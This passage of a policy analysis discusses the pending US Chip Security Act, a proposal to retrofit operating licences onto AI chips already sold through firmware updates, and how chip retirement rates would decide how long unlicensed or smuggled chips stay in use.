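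The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century. As described then, the act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Neither would let an overseer stop an agent, and the requirement would not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

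### Chips already in use

A law that required operating licences in new chips would leave the old ones running without them. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes adding licences to chips already sold through a firmware update, and making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. This could persuade a large cloud company, but someone with smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and would keep the old firmware.

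The published estimates are not enough to calculate how long unlicensed chips would stay in use, because they do not include the rate at which owners retire old chips. Ansari's four years is the time that new chips would need to become widespread, and a growing company can buy new chips while keeping every old one working. If owners retired a third of the remaining old chips each year, about 20% would still be in use after four years, compared with about 66% if they retired a tenth each year.

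Even an accurate industry average for how long chips stay in use could be misleading. Cloud companies replace chips when newer ones do the same work more cheaply. But an owner who can't buy replacements because of export controls has good reason to keep old chips running until they fail, and those are the chips a licence system is meant to stop.
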